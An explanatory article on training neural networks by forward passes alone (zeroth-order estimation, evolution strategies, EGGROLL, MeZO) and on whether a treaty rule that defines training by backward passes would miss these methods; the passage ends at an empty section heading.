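# Training AI without backpropagation, and whether a treaty test based on backward passes would miss it

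## What is a backward-pass test, and which training methods fall outside it?

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training a network means changing its weights until its output becomes useful. Developers train nearly all large AI models by backpropagation. They run the network forwards on an example, measure how far the output was from the right one, and then work backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error.

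Lawmakers are interested in training because at the frontier it takes enormous amounts of computing, so it is one of the few stages of AI development that a government can hope to see. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the main thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Neither imposes any duty on inference, the running of a finished model for its users. Thresholds like these depend on distinguishing training from inference, but the difference is not obvious from outside because both run on the same chips and consist mostly of the same matrix multiplications.

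A treaty could define training as computation that runs backward passes to update a network's weights, and leave other computation unregulated. But some methods update the weights without a backward pass, so this test would miss them. Following a single training step by hand helps show which methods these are and why they fall outside the test.

### One training step by hand

The smallest network that shows all the parts has two weights in a row. It multiplies an input x by the weight w₁ to get an intermediate value h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get the output y. If x is 2, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 3, then h is 1 and y is 3. This calculation from input to output is the forward pass. A real network has many layers, with thousands of intermediate values in each and a simple non-linear function between layers, but the calculation runs in the same order.

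Suppose the right answer was 5. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. Here it is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, (3 − 5)² = 4. For a language model, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The backward pass finds them by starting at the output and applying the chain rule of calculus, one layer at a time:

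- The slope of the loss with respect to y is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
- The slope for w₂ is that number times the value that w₂ multiplied: −4 × 1 = −4.
- To get any further back, the pass needs the slope for h as well: −4 × w₂ = −12.
- The slope for w₁ is −12 × 2 = −24.

The −12 in the third line is the error signal passed back to the layer below. It is used only to calculate that layer's slope and has no effect on w₂.

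Plain gradient descent then updates each weight by subtracting a small multiple of its slope. With a multiple of 0.01, w₂ goes from 3 to 3.04 and w₁ from 0.5 to 0.74. A second forward pass gives an output of about 4.5 and a loss of about 0.25, down from 4.

The backward pass used h and x again, so the machine had to keep them. *Approximations in Deep Learning* (2022) lists this storage among the main differences between training and inference, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) accounts separately for the activation memory of training and the smaller buffer needed for forward-only work. During inference, a chip can discard most of a layer's intermediate values as soon as the next layer has read them.

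Few developers use the plain update. An optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into weight changes. Adam, a common one, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent slopes and one of their squares. These averages, called the optimizer state, take up a good deal of memory. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained most of their models with Adam but switched to another optimizer, Adafactor, for those above a billion parameters because of memory limits.

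The update is also separate from the backward pass. In gradient accumulation, for example, a machine processes several small batches, adds up their gradients and changes the weights once at the end. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses this separation to try to recognise training from a chip's physical signals. In its recordings, the signal is relatively flat during the forward and backward passes and generally dips visibly at the update.

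### What each pass costs

The usual estimate of training compute follows from the same small example. In the forward pass, the machine multiplies once for each weight and, in a wider layer, adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight per token, so the forward passes take about 2ND operations for a model with N parameters and D training tokens.

The backward pass costs about twice as much, because each layer has two jobs. *Performance Analysis of DNN Inference/Training with Convolution and non-Convolution Operations* (2023) sets them out: one gradient with respect to the layer's parameters, for the update, and one with respect to its input, to hand to the layer before. In the example these were the −4 for w₂ and the −12 for h. In a full-sized layer each is a matrix multiplication about as large as the forward one, so the backward passes come to 4ND. (The first layer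 has nobody to hand an error to, a saving that disappears in a deep network.) The total is

C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND.

For a model with 8 billion parameters (N = 8 × 10⁹) trained on 1 trillion tokens (D = 10¹²), the forward passes take 1.6 × 10²² FLOP and the backward passes take 3.2 × 10²². The total is 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about one two-hundredth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of a transformer (the architecture language models use) that compares each token with the others in its context. Kaplan and colleagues give attention its own term, which grows with the length of the context. With the proportions they treat as standard, the ratio of this term to the main one is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width, which is the number of values that carry each token from layer to layer. A model 4,096 values wide that reads 8,192 tokens at a time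 thus needs about a sixth more compute than 2N per token. At 131,072 tokens, the attention term is well over twice the main one, and 6ND is no longer a fair estimate. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) applies the same factor of three to attention when it adds the backward pass to the forward one, so the split between the passes stays the same.

Engineers short of memory also discard intermediate values and recompute them during the backward pass, which can add as much as one more forward pass, or another 2ND. Whether this counts towards training compute is a matter of convention. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models exclude recomputation and otherwise use 6ND for large language models, with a permitted error of 30 per cent. The factor of six remains standard, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) bases its compute estimates on it.

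These numbers allow methods to be compared in forward-pass equivalents, where one equivalent is the compute of one forward pass over the same data. A backpropagation step counts as three. A method that runs the network forwards twice and then updates the weights counts as two, and one that scores thirty altered copies of the model on the same data counts as thirty. The unit measures only arithmetic. It does not measure memory, running time, or how much each update improves the model, which differs enormously between methods.

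### The test and its attractions

A backward-pass test is a legal rule that counts a computation as AI training only if it runs backward passes to update weights. The computation must both carry derivatives of a loss back through the layers of a network and use the results to change the network's weights. Researchers often run backward passes without changing the weights, for example to find which words of a prompt most influenced an answer, and the test does not count this analysis as training.

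The test only classifies computations, so a treaty would still need a threshold and a rule about which operations count towards it. The total for the 8-billion-parameter run is 4.8 × 10²² FLOP if the whole run counts and 3.2 × 10²² if only the backward passes count. The choice of rule matters more in reinforcement learning, where each update may require a great deal of text, all generated by forward passes. One option is to count those forward passes, as the European Commission's guidelines do for private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

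A drafter would want such a test mainly because it fits current practice. The European Commission describes essentially all of today's general-purpose models as neural networks trained through a succession of forward and backward passes. It says this to explain how to estimate compute, and does not make backward passes a condition of anything. Still, a rule based on backward passes would catch the training of practically every existing frontier model. It would also catch less resource-intensive methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, because the error signal still has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the added ones.

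The second attraction is that ordinary inference never triggers the test. Inference involves only a forward pass, so a company could serve a model to hundreds of millions of people without meeting the definition. This is very useful for a treaty. One of the three policy goals in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is to verify that a known data centre is not conducting a large training run, and one of the methods they find promising relies on a physical difference between training and inference. Inspectors would restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that enough data could pass for text inference but too little for the gradients that chips exchange in a distributed training run.

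Training and inference also differ in energy use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues from the 6ND count that training takes three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. It concludes that an operator can shift the energy around or train less, but cannot close the gap without giving up the weight updates. This is right for backpropagation, but it rests on the unstated assumption that updating the weights requires a backward pass, which a backward-pass test would write into law.

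The test also specifies a definite operation, unlike words such as "learning" or "optimization". Lawyers can argue at length about whether a system that stores notes between conversations is learning. But anyone who can read a program's code can tell whether it computes the derivative of a loss layer by layer, from the output back.

A backward pass is a calculation and does not correspond to any particular chip instruction. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) describes an accelerator whose compiler has no native gradient operation, so the engine appears to be capable only of inference. It can still run a whole training loop, because the programmer can write the backward pass as a second network of calculations, using the same operations as the forward pass. A treaty test based on finding "backward" instructions on the chip would therefore miss ordinary backpropagation as well as the alternatives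 to it.

A backward-pass test is best treated as a candidate, since no known law or published treaty draft uses one. Existing wordings tend to be broader. The AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes training as fitting a system's "learnable parameters" and names no method. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements, defines a compute threshold as a quantity of FLOP or a processing speed, without mentioning whether the computation runs forward or backward. But the test is a natural choice, and an inspector could end up applying it under a treaty that never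 mentions it if the inspector's instruments recognise training only by its backward passes.

### The methods that fall outside

The slope for w₁ in the two-weight network can also be estimated without a backward pass. One forward pass with w₁ at 0.5 gives a loss of 4, and a second with w₁ raised to 0.51 gives a loss of about 3.764. Dividing the change in loss by 0.01 gives a slope of −23.6, which is close to the true −24 and accurate enough to update w₁. Each forward pass, taken alone, looks exactly like inference.

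This is the idea behind zeroth-order optimization. Changing the weights one at a time would take 8 billion extra forward passes per update for the model above, so practical versions change them all at once in a random direction. *Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic method, which is to measure the change in loss, divide it by the size of the step, and multiply the result by the direction. This gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient, and the noise grows with the number of weights.

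Evolution strategies are closely related but usually use more altered copies of the model. The trainer scores each copy and moves the weights towards those of the copies that scored well. The score can be a loss or a reward, such as whether the model solved a maths problem.

A forward gradient uses the exact slope of the loss along the chosen direction, where the zeroth-order recipe estimates it by taking a small step. This exact slope, called the directional derivative, is the value the estimate approaches as the step shrinks to nothing. Software can compute it during the forward pass by carrying a second number alongside each intermediate value. Liu and colleagues treat forward gradients as a baseline for zeroth-order methods, a rough upper bound on what the plain versions could achieve. Because the method computes a derivative of the loss without a backward pass, a treaty rule about "computing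 gradients" might catch it, but a rule about backward passes would not.

The other two families do not use a single error signal for the whole network. In the forward-forward algorithm, each layer has its own objective, to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data, and it adjusts its weights after two forward passes, one on each kind. Local learning rules are a looser group in which each layer changes its weights using signals available at that layer. Some strengthen the connection between units that are active together and compute no derivatives. Others give each layer or block of layers its own loss. In one variant, direct feedback alignment, the output error goes directly to every layer through fixed random connections. The test's wording matters for methods that split a network into a few large blocks and run backpropagation inside each block, because these methods still run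 backward passes, though short ones.

The families of methods in the table all change a model's weights, which makes them training in the ordinary sense. Letting a model reason for longer or sampling many answers can get more out of it at inference, but leaves the weights unchanged. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that such inference techniques may make the line between training and inference an unreliable boundary for regulation, and that may well be right.

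| Family | What it measures | Does it compute a derivative? | Does an error signal travel backwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, for comparison | The slope of the loss for every weight | Yes, the full gradient | Yes, through every layer |
| Zeroth-order optimization | The loss at slightly altered weights | No, it estimates a slope from differences in loss | No |
| Evolution strategies | The loss or reward of many randomly altered copies | No | No |
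| Forward gradient | The exact slope of the loss along a chosen direction | Yes, one directional derivative per direction | No |
| Forward-forward algorithm | How strongly each layer responds to real and to fake data | Yes, but only of a layer's own objective | No, nothing passes from one layer to the layer before |
| Local learning rules | Signals available at each layer, such as its activity or a local loss | In some versions, within a layer or block | Not through the whole network; in some versions within a block, or straight from the output to each layer |

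## How do forward passes alone show which way to change the weights?

A forward pass produces one number, the loss, but an update needs a number for every weight. Forward-only methods have to estimate those numbers from differences between losses, so a single zeroth-order estimate is very noisy. The estimate is correct on average, and a short formula gives the size of the noise.

### The two-point estimator

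Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, gave the usual recipe its name, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), although the idea of random search directions is older. One estimate takes five steps:

1. Toss a coin for each weight. The result is a direction z, a list of +1s and −1s as long as the list of weights w.
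2. Add a small multiple ε of z to the weights and run a forward pass to get the loss.
3. Subtract the same multiple from the original weights and run the same data again.
4. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2ε. This gives the slope of the loss along z.
5. Multiply z by that slope.

In symbols, with L for the loss, the estimate is

ĝ = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε × z.

The gradient estimate has one entry per weight, so an optimizer can use it as it would use a gradient from backpropagation. To improve the estimate, a trainer can repeat the steps with new directions and average the results.

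A loss with two weights is enough to check this by hand. Let the loss be x² + 3y, the current weights (1, 1) and the step size 0.1. The true gradient at these weights is (2, 3). Only the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) need to be tried, because their opposites, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), give the same estimates.

| Direction z | Loss at w + 0.1z | Loss at w − 0.1z | Slope along z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
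| (1, 1) | 4.51 | 3.51 | 5 | (5, 5) |
| (1, −1) | 3.91 | 4.11 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

The mean of the two estimates is exactly (2, 3). Neither is very accurate alone, and the lower one has the wrong sign for x.

The slope along z is the sum of the individual slopes with the signs of z attached, here 2z₁ + 3z₂. Multiplying by z₁ gives the estimate for x, which is 2 + 3z₁z₂ because z₁² is always 1. The product z₁z₂ is +1 as often as −1, so the second term averages to zero and the mean estimate is 2, the slope of x. In a network with d weights, the estimate for each weight is its own slope plus every other weight's slope with a random sign. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) gives the general version of this argument. It holds whenever the entries of z have variance one and are uncorrelated, so Gaussian directions work as well as coin tosses.

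Measuring on both sides is slightly more accurate than measuring on one. The loss at the original weights is 4, so a one-sided measurement along (1, 1) gives (4.51 − 4) / 0.1 = 5.1. The extra 0.1 comes from the curve of x², and the two-sided difference cancels it. For losses with more complicated curves, the two-sided difference still has a small error, which shrinks with the square of the step. One-sided measurements are still popular because many directions can share a single forward pass at the original weights, so the same compute covers nearly twice as many directions.

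### How fast the noise grows

A fair measure of an estimate is its relative squared error, which is its squared distance from the true gradient divided by the gradient's squared length. The estimate (5, 5) differs from the gradient (2, 3) by (3, 2), so its squared distance is 9 + 4 = 13. The gradient's squared length is 4 + 9 = 13, so the relative squared error is 1. It is also 1 for the estimate (−1, 1).

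The general formula follows from the random signs. For any one weight, the expected squared error is the sum of the squares of all the other slopes. Adding this up over d weights counts each squared slope d − 1 times, and averaging over n independent directions divides the total by n. The relative squared error is therefore

(d − 1) / n,

which is 1 for two weights and one direction. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*, state it for coin-toss directions and small steps. Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, derive a version for other kinds of noise, in which Gaussian directions give (d + 1) / n. At a billion weights nobody would notice the difference.

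For a model with 8 billion weights, a gradient estimate from one direction has a relative squared error of about 8 billion. The estimate is typically about 89,000 times as long as the true gradient and almost perpendicular to it. Still, a small enough step against the estimate never increases the loss on the measured batch, because the estimate is the slope along a line multiplied by the direction of that line. Most of the movement is sideways, so the trainer has to take tiny steps to keep it from raising the loss more than the downhill movement lowers it.

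If the gradient has length ‖g‖, the step size is η and the sharpest curvature of the loss is K, then a step along the true gradient lowers the loss by at least η‖g‖² − ½Kη²‖g‖². The random estimate has the same average but d times the squared length, so a step along it lowers the loss on average by at least η‖g‖² − ½Kη²d‖g‖². The best step size therefore falls from 1/K to 1/(Kd), and the guaranteed gain per update falls by the same factor of d.

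A trainer can reduce the error by averaging over more directions. To hold the error fixed as the model grows, the trainer has to increase n in proportion to d. The compute for each forward pass also grows in proportion to d, so the compute per update grows with d², compared with d for backpropagation. To get the relative squared error down to 1 for the 8-billion-weight model, a trainer would need about 8 billion directions and 16 billion forward passes for a single update. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient on the same data with the compute of three forward passes.

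If the trainer tests only a few directions per update and makes many small updates, the number of updates needed grows with d, so the total number of loss evaluations does too. Duchi and colleagues prove a bound for k updates with m loss evaluations each. As long as m is well below d, the remaining error in that bound depends on d/(mk), so the total number of evaluations matters but not how the trainer divides them among updates.

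### What the classical theorems assume

Spall's main result for SPSA, in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (1998), is that it reaches the same accuracy as the older method of changing one weight at a time, in the same number of updates but with d times fewer loss measurements. This is an improvement over the older method, but it doesn't solve the problem above. In Spall's simulation of a wastewater treatment plant controlled by a neural network with 412 weights, the older method takes 824 measurements per update and SPSA takes two. Over 80 updates, this comes to 65,920 measurements against 160.

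This is a large saving, but the comparison does not include backpropagation. Spall advises using direct gradients where they are conveniently and reliably available. The result is also asymptotic, so it describes late training, close to a minimum. The slopes there are nearly zero, so they cause almost no error in each other's estimates. The remaining error comes from noise in the loss measurements, which affects both methods about equally at each update. Early in training, when the slopes are large, the error they cause in SPSA's estimates is large too.

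Spall's convergence proof also has technical conditions. The loss must be several times differentiable near the minimum, the step sizes must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, and the entries of z must not come too close to zero too often. Coin tosses satisfy this last condition and Gaussian noise does not, because Spall's formula divides by each entry of z where the version above multiplies. (For entries of ±1 the two are the same.)

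Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, find that forward-only methods using Gaussian directions usually need at most d times as many iterations as gradient methods. The guarantee is for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys to get stuck in. In a preprint of the same title, Nesterov (2011) explains why forward-only methods had been out of use for decades. Since the early 1980s, programmers had known how to compute every slope of a function with at most four times the computation needed for the function itself, which seemed to remove the last argument for avoiding derivatives. One of his reasons for returning to forward-only methods is that fast differentiation has to store all the intermediate results, and some applications lack the memory. Memory is still the main reason for using forward-only methods on language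 models.

Duchi and colleagues prove that no cleverer scheme can avoid the factor of d in the worst case. To get within δ of the lowest possible loss, methods with access to gradients need on the order of 1/δ² iterations. Methods that see only pairs of loss values need on the order of d/δ², and none can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof uses losses that are linear in the weights, where each of the d weights has a hidden sign and every wrong guess adds the same amount to the loss. An algorithm that sees only two loss values per iteration learns very little about the d signs each time.

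Both losses must also be measured on the same data. If the trainer can evaluate each sample only once, the number of evaluations needed rises to d²/δ² in the worst case, because the difficulty of the sample no longer cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. With about d evaluations per update, the trainer can match gradient methods in the number of updates needed. Duchi and colleagues point out that the two approaches would then use similar amounts of computation if each entry of the gradient took as much computation as one evaluation of the loss. But backpropagation computes all d entries with about as much computation as three evaluations.

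These theorems do not settle what happens in a real network, because a language model's loss is not convex and is surely not the worst case either. The variance formula applies more broadly because it needs only a smooth loss and a small step. But the amount of harm the noise does varies. Sideways movement is harmless where the loss is flat, which is probably why fine-tuning a pretrained model takes far fewer updates than a factor of d would suggest.

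### Searching fewer directions

Several researchers have tried to reduce d, because the variance grows with it. Liu and colleagues, whose position paper defends zeroth-order methods as underexplored, blame much of the methods' poor reputation on the habit of perturbing every weight separately. They recommend restricting z to a subspace with r dimensions, where r is much smaller than d, so that the variance grows with r instead. However, the average estimate is then only the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace, so a badly chosen subspace misses most of the gradient. Liu and colleagues also set the field a target of finding methods whose number of loss evaluations grows more slowly than d. Neither plain averaging nor measuring the weights one by one meets it.

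Hübotter and colleagues use information that the forward pass already provides to choose better directions to test. If changing a layer's weights does not change the layer's output on the current data, it cannot change the loss either, so testing that direction is a waste. They therefore shape the random noise to match the inputs that the layer receives. On multilayer and convolutional networks, the resulting estimates align better with the gradient from backpropagation than estimates from unshaped noise.

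A related trick perturbs the outputs of a layer's units instead of its weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but only 1,000 outputs to perturb, and a multiplication converts the output slopes into weight slopes. Hübotter and colleagues caution that the advantage weakens when one loss covers a whole batch of examples or when the trainer perturbs many layers at once, and a trainer of large models would want to do both.

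Chaubard and colleagues split the model into independent experts, each with its own share of the data and its own loss, so that noise in one expert's weights no longer disturbs the estimates for the others. The variance formula predicts that four equal experts with separate losses should have a quarter of the error of four with a single summed loss. Chaubard and colleagues measured a 4.02-fold reduction on a fixed objective, so the formula holds up well in a small working language model. But the experts can't learn from each other, which is a serious drawback for a model that is supposed to be general.

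### Evolution strategies estimate a gradient too

Evolution strategies look like a different idea, closer to breeding than to calculus. In the Gaussian version, each of N copies has random noise of size σ on its weights, and the update adds up all the noise, counting each copy's in proportion to its score. With w for the weights, vᵢ for the noise of copy i, f for the score and α for the step size, the update is

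w ← w + α × (1/Nσ) × Σ f(w + σvᵢ) vᵢ.

If the trainer also makes a copy with noise −v for every copy with noise v, each pair's terms combine into [f(w + σv) − f(w − σv)] × v. Apart from constant factors, this is the two-point estimator with Gaussian directions, except that f is a score to raise rather than a loss to lower. Leaving out the mirrored copies changes how much the estimate varies, but not its average.

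With σ above zero, the average is the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the mean score of randomly perturbed copies of the current model. This lets the method learn from rewards that have no useful slope. For example, a reward might be 1 if a single weight w is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so backpropagation can't show which way to change w. The smoothed reward is the probability that w plus noise is positive. It rises gradually from 0 to 1 as w increases, with a slope of about 0.4/σ at w = 0.

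*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) shows when smoothing makes no difference in a large model. A random Gaussian vector in d dimensions has length about √d, so each noisy copy is roughly σ√d from the current weights. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the model grows, the copies stay in a region where the score is nearly linear, and the average update converges to the ordinary gradient. For scores that are cubic functions of the weights, the difference between the average update and the gradient is of order σ²d. This difference vanishes if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, stays constant if σ shrinks at that rate, and can grow without limit if σ shrinks more slowly.

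The theorem allows the score to have jumps, as long as the score is smooth in some small region around the current weights. It also assumes that the score grows no faster than a polynomial and that neither the gradient nor the weight vector gets longer as the model grows. Because the weight vector doesn't get longer, a typical weight is no larger than about 1/√d, so the condition on σ amounts to requiring that the noise be small compared with the weights.

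This theorem describes the average over an infinite population. The estimate from a real population of N copies still has a relative squared error of about d/N around that average, so the theorem does not reduce the compute the method needs. But it does mean that an ES run with little noise follows the gradient on average, although no step computes a derivative. Legal wording based on the term "gradient" would therefore be open to dispute over whether such a run counts.

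### EGGROLL and low-rank noise

Plain ES is also slow on graphics processors. These chips are fast when they can read a weight from memory once and use it for many inputs, as when they serve a thousand users with one model. If each of a thousand copies of the model has its own noise on every weight, the processor has to fetch or generate a new number for almost every multiplication and spends most of its time waiting for memory.

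Sarkar and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called EGGROLL. A weight matrix with m rows and n columns would normally need m × n random numbers per copy. EGGROLL draws two thin matrices, A with m rows and r columns and B with n rows and r columns, and uses the product ABᵀ/√r as the noise, where r is the rank of the noise. At rank one, A and B are single columns, and the noise on the weight in row i and column j is the i-th entry of A times the j-th entry of B. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank-one noise takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

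The saving carries over to the forward pass. For an input u, the output of the noisy layer is the output of the original layer plus a correction:

(W + σABᵀ/√r) u = Wu + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀu).

All copies share the weights W, so the processor can do the compute-heavy multiplication by W for the whole population at once, as in ordinary inference. Each copy then adds its own correction, which takes little compute. Sarkar and colleagues report up to 91 per cent of the throughput of pure batch inference.

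In each update, every worker draws its noise from a known random seed, runs its copy forwards and gets a score. The workers send each other only these scores. Every worker then regenerates all the noise from the seeds, multiplies each piece by its score, and adds the sum to the weights. The noise in each trial is low-rank, but a sum of many rank-one matrices can have any rank up to their number, so with a large enough population the update can change the weight matrix in any way. LoRA, by contrast, restricts what the model can learn to a low-rank change.

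It may seem surprising that such crude noise works. At rank one, all the weights in a row share a factor, and so do all the weights in a column. But the noise on each weight still has variance one and no correlation with the noise on any other weight, which was all that the averaging argument needed. The sharing does make the sizes of the noise rise and fall together along a row or column, and this adds some variance. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how much. For N independent directions, each tried with both signs, the relative squared error is

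[mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r] / N.

Full Gaussian noise would give the mn + 1 term, and the rest is the extra error from using low-rank noise. At a width of 4,096, mn + 1 is about 16.8 million and rank one adds 16,386, an increase of 0.098 per cent. The increase is small because each weight shares a row or column with only about 8,000 others, while the noise in its estimate comes from all 16.8 million. In a 2-by-2 matrix, where most weights share a row or column, rank one would triple the error. The calculation treats the score as linear around the current weights, which is reasonable for small noise.

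### When low rank pushes the wrong way

The variance formula describes how updates scatter around their average. Kaya and Hashemi found that the average itself can point in the wrong direction when the rank is low and σ is not vanishingly small.

Full Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in any direction. Smoothing a score with it flattens the bumps, but the average update is still the exact gradient of the smoothed score. Low-rank noise is more likely to point in some directions than others, but EGGROLL weights it by the formula that is correct for full Gaussian noise. This mismatch weakens some components of the average update more than others, so the update may not point along the gradient. It may not even be the gradient of any function, so there may be no quantity that the algorithm is steadily improving. Kaya and Hashemi prove that only spherically symmetric noise guarantees that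 the average update is the gradient of some function, whatever the score. SPSA's coin tosses therefore don't guarantee this either when the step has a finite size.

Their worst example is a score made of cosine waves over a 2-by-2 weight matrix, with σ = 1 and rank one. Setting all four weights to zero is a strict local optimum of both the score and its smoothed version. But near that point, the average EGGROLL update pushes the weights away along one direction, so a run that started very close to the optimum would drift off. At rank two, the average update pushes the weights back toward the optimum.

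This counterexample was built to cause problems, with a tiny matrix and enough noise to carry the copies well past the peak they are supposed to climb. If the score is quadratic, the average update equals the true gradient at every rank and noise level. For other smooth scores, the leading error due to low rank is proportional to σ²/r, so halving the noise cuts it to a quarter. Sarkar and colleagues had already proved that the rank-one update converges to the gradient as models grow, under a condition on the noise that can be stricter than the one for full Gaussian noise. The counterexample doesn't contradict this theorem, because it is far from the large-model limit. Kaya and Hashemi designed a correction that combines estimates at two different ranks, but in their language-model runs it was not worth the extra compute.

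Kaya and Hashemi had more success reducing the number of forward passes per direction. EGGROLL as released runs each direction twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted, so that the part of the score unrelated to the noise, such as the difficulty of the questions, cancels out. They run each direction once and subtract the average score of the other copies, which removes nearly the same part. This covers twice as many directions with the same number of forward passes, which halves the mean squared error of the estimate in transformer blocks. The error still grows with the number of weights.

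## How well can a pretrained language model be fine-tuned by forward passes?

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model from loss values alone is far from the worst case, in which training slows down in proportion to the number of weights and would be useless for a model with billions of them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed this with MeZO (memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer), a careful implementation of the two-point estimator with one random direction per update. On short language tasks, MeZO came fairly close to ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion weights, and it also ran on one with 66 billion. It needed no more memory than inference, but about 43 times as much computation as backpropagation.

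### Fine-tuning in the memory of inference

The two-point estimator uses the same random direction for both forward passes and for the update. A simple program would store that direction, which has one number per weight, and so need twice the memory of inference. MeZO stores only the random seed and regenerates the direction from it each time. It changes the weights in place instead of making altered copies. It adds ε times the direction for the first forward pass, subtracts 2ε times the direction for the second, and adds ε times the direction back to restore the original weights. It then generates the direction a fourth time for the update.

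For speed, the program handles one weight matrix at a time, so it needs spare memory for the largest one. That memory is 0.86 GB for the 66-billion-weight version of OPT, a family of open models that Meta released in 2022.

The record of a run is also tiny, because each update can be stored as a seed and a slope. Malladi and colleagues calculate that 20,000 updates to the 66-billion-weight model fit in less than 0.1 MB, compared with 38 MB for a LoRA file. Anyone who has the original model can rebuild the fine-tuned one from this record, without the training data or any forward passes.

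In the MeZO paper's measurements, fine-tuning OPT-13B took 26 GB of GPU memory with MeZO and 316 GB with Adam, about 12 times as much. For OPT-30B, MeZO took 58 GB, which fits on one 80 GB GPU, while Adam needed eight such GPUs. The Adam set-up was a standard one without recomputation or other memory-saving techniques, which could narrow the gap.

### How close MeZO comes to backpropagation

The first tests used RoBERTa-large, an older model with 350 million weights that fills gaps in text. The six tasks included judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. Malladi and colleagues report that, with 512 training examples per class, MeZO comes within 5 per cent of Adam on every task, but this is true only if one picks the best variant of MeZO for each task. The plain version, which trains all the weights, is 5.7 points behind Adam on one inference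 task and 6.1 behind on another. It averages 80.1 over the six tasks, against 83.8 for Adam. With 16 examples per class, its largest gap is 11 points.

MeZO beat Adam or came within a point of it on 7 of 11 tasks when fine-tuning OPT-13B with 1,000 training examples per task. The MeZO column below shows the best result from three variants: training all the weights, LoRA, and prefix-tuning, which trains a few added vectors that the model treats as extra context.

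| Task | What the model has to do | Untrained | MeZO | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Judge whether a film review is positive | 58.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| RTE | Judge whether one statement follows from another | 59.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| CB | The same, with "maybe" as a third answer | 46.4 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 59.0 | 73.8 | 77.1 |
| WSC | Decide what a pronoun refers to | 38.5 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
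| WiC | Decide whether a word means the same in two sentences | 55.0 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| MultiRC | Judge whether an answer about a paragraph is correct | 46.9 | 63.7 | 71.1 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 80.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill a gap in a sentence about a passage | 81.2 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
| SQuAD | Answer a question from a passage | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| DROP | Answer a question that takes some reasoning about a passage | 14.6 | 31.4 | 31.3 |

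Three of the seven successes are weak evidence. On COPA and ReCoRD, Adam left the model worse than it was before training, so MeZO could beat Adam without improving the model. On WSC, Adam's score of 63.5 is also the score of plain MeZO at 13, 30 and 66 billion weights, and of a simple linear classifier. Most likely they all learned to give the more common answer every time. On the other four tasks, SST-2, RTE, SQuAD and DROP, MeZO matched a fine-tuning run that had clearly improved the model. On CB, WiC and MultiRC, MeZO scored 7 to 14 points below Adam.

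The Adam baseline could also have been stronger. *GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for Adam on the same model, including 80.9 on RTE and 94.6 on CB. MeZO's best variants come within a point of those scores on only two of the nine tasks that both papers cover. Adam's higher scores are probably due in part to longer training, because Tan and colleagues gave every method 20,000 updates, while Adam had only 625 in the earlier tests.

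Malladi and colleagues had no Adam runs for comparison on OPT-30B or OPT-66B. MeZO with prefix-tuning raised OPT-66B's score from 48.1 to 85.0 on SQuAD and from 57.5 to 93.6 on SST-2. But on RTE, OPT-66B ended slightly below its score before fine-tuning, and training all its weights on SQuAD failed without further tuning of the settings.

MeZO can also train on a score that has no useful slope. On SQuAD, Malladi and colleagues used it to optimize F1, a measure of the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and raised the score from 46.2 to 78.5. Optimizing the ordinary loss, which is smooth, worked better and raised F1 to 84.7.

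### Why billions of weights do not defeat it

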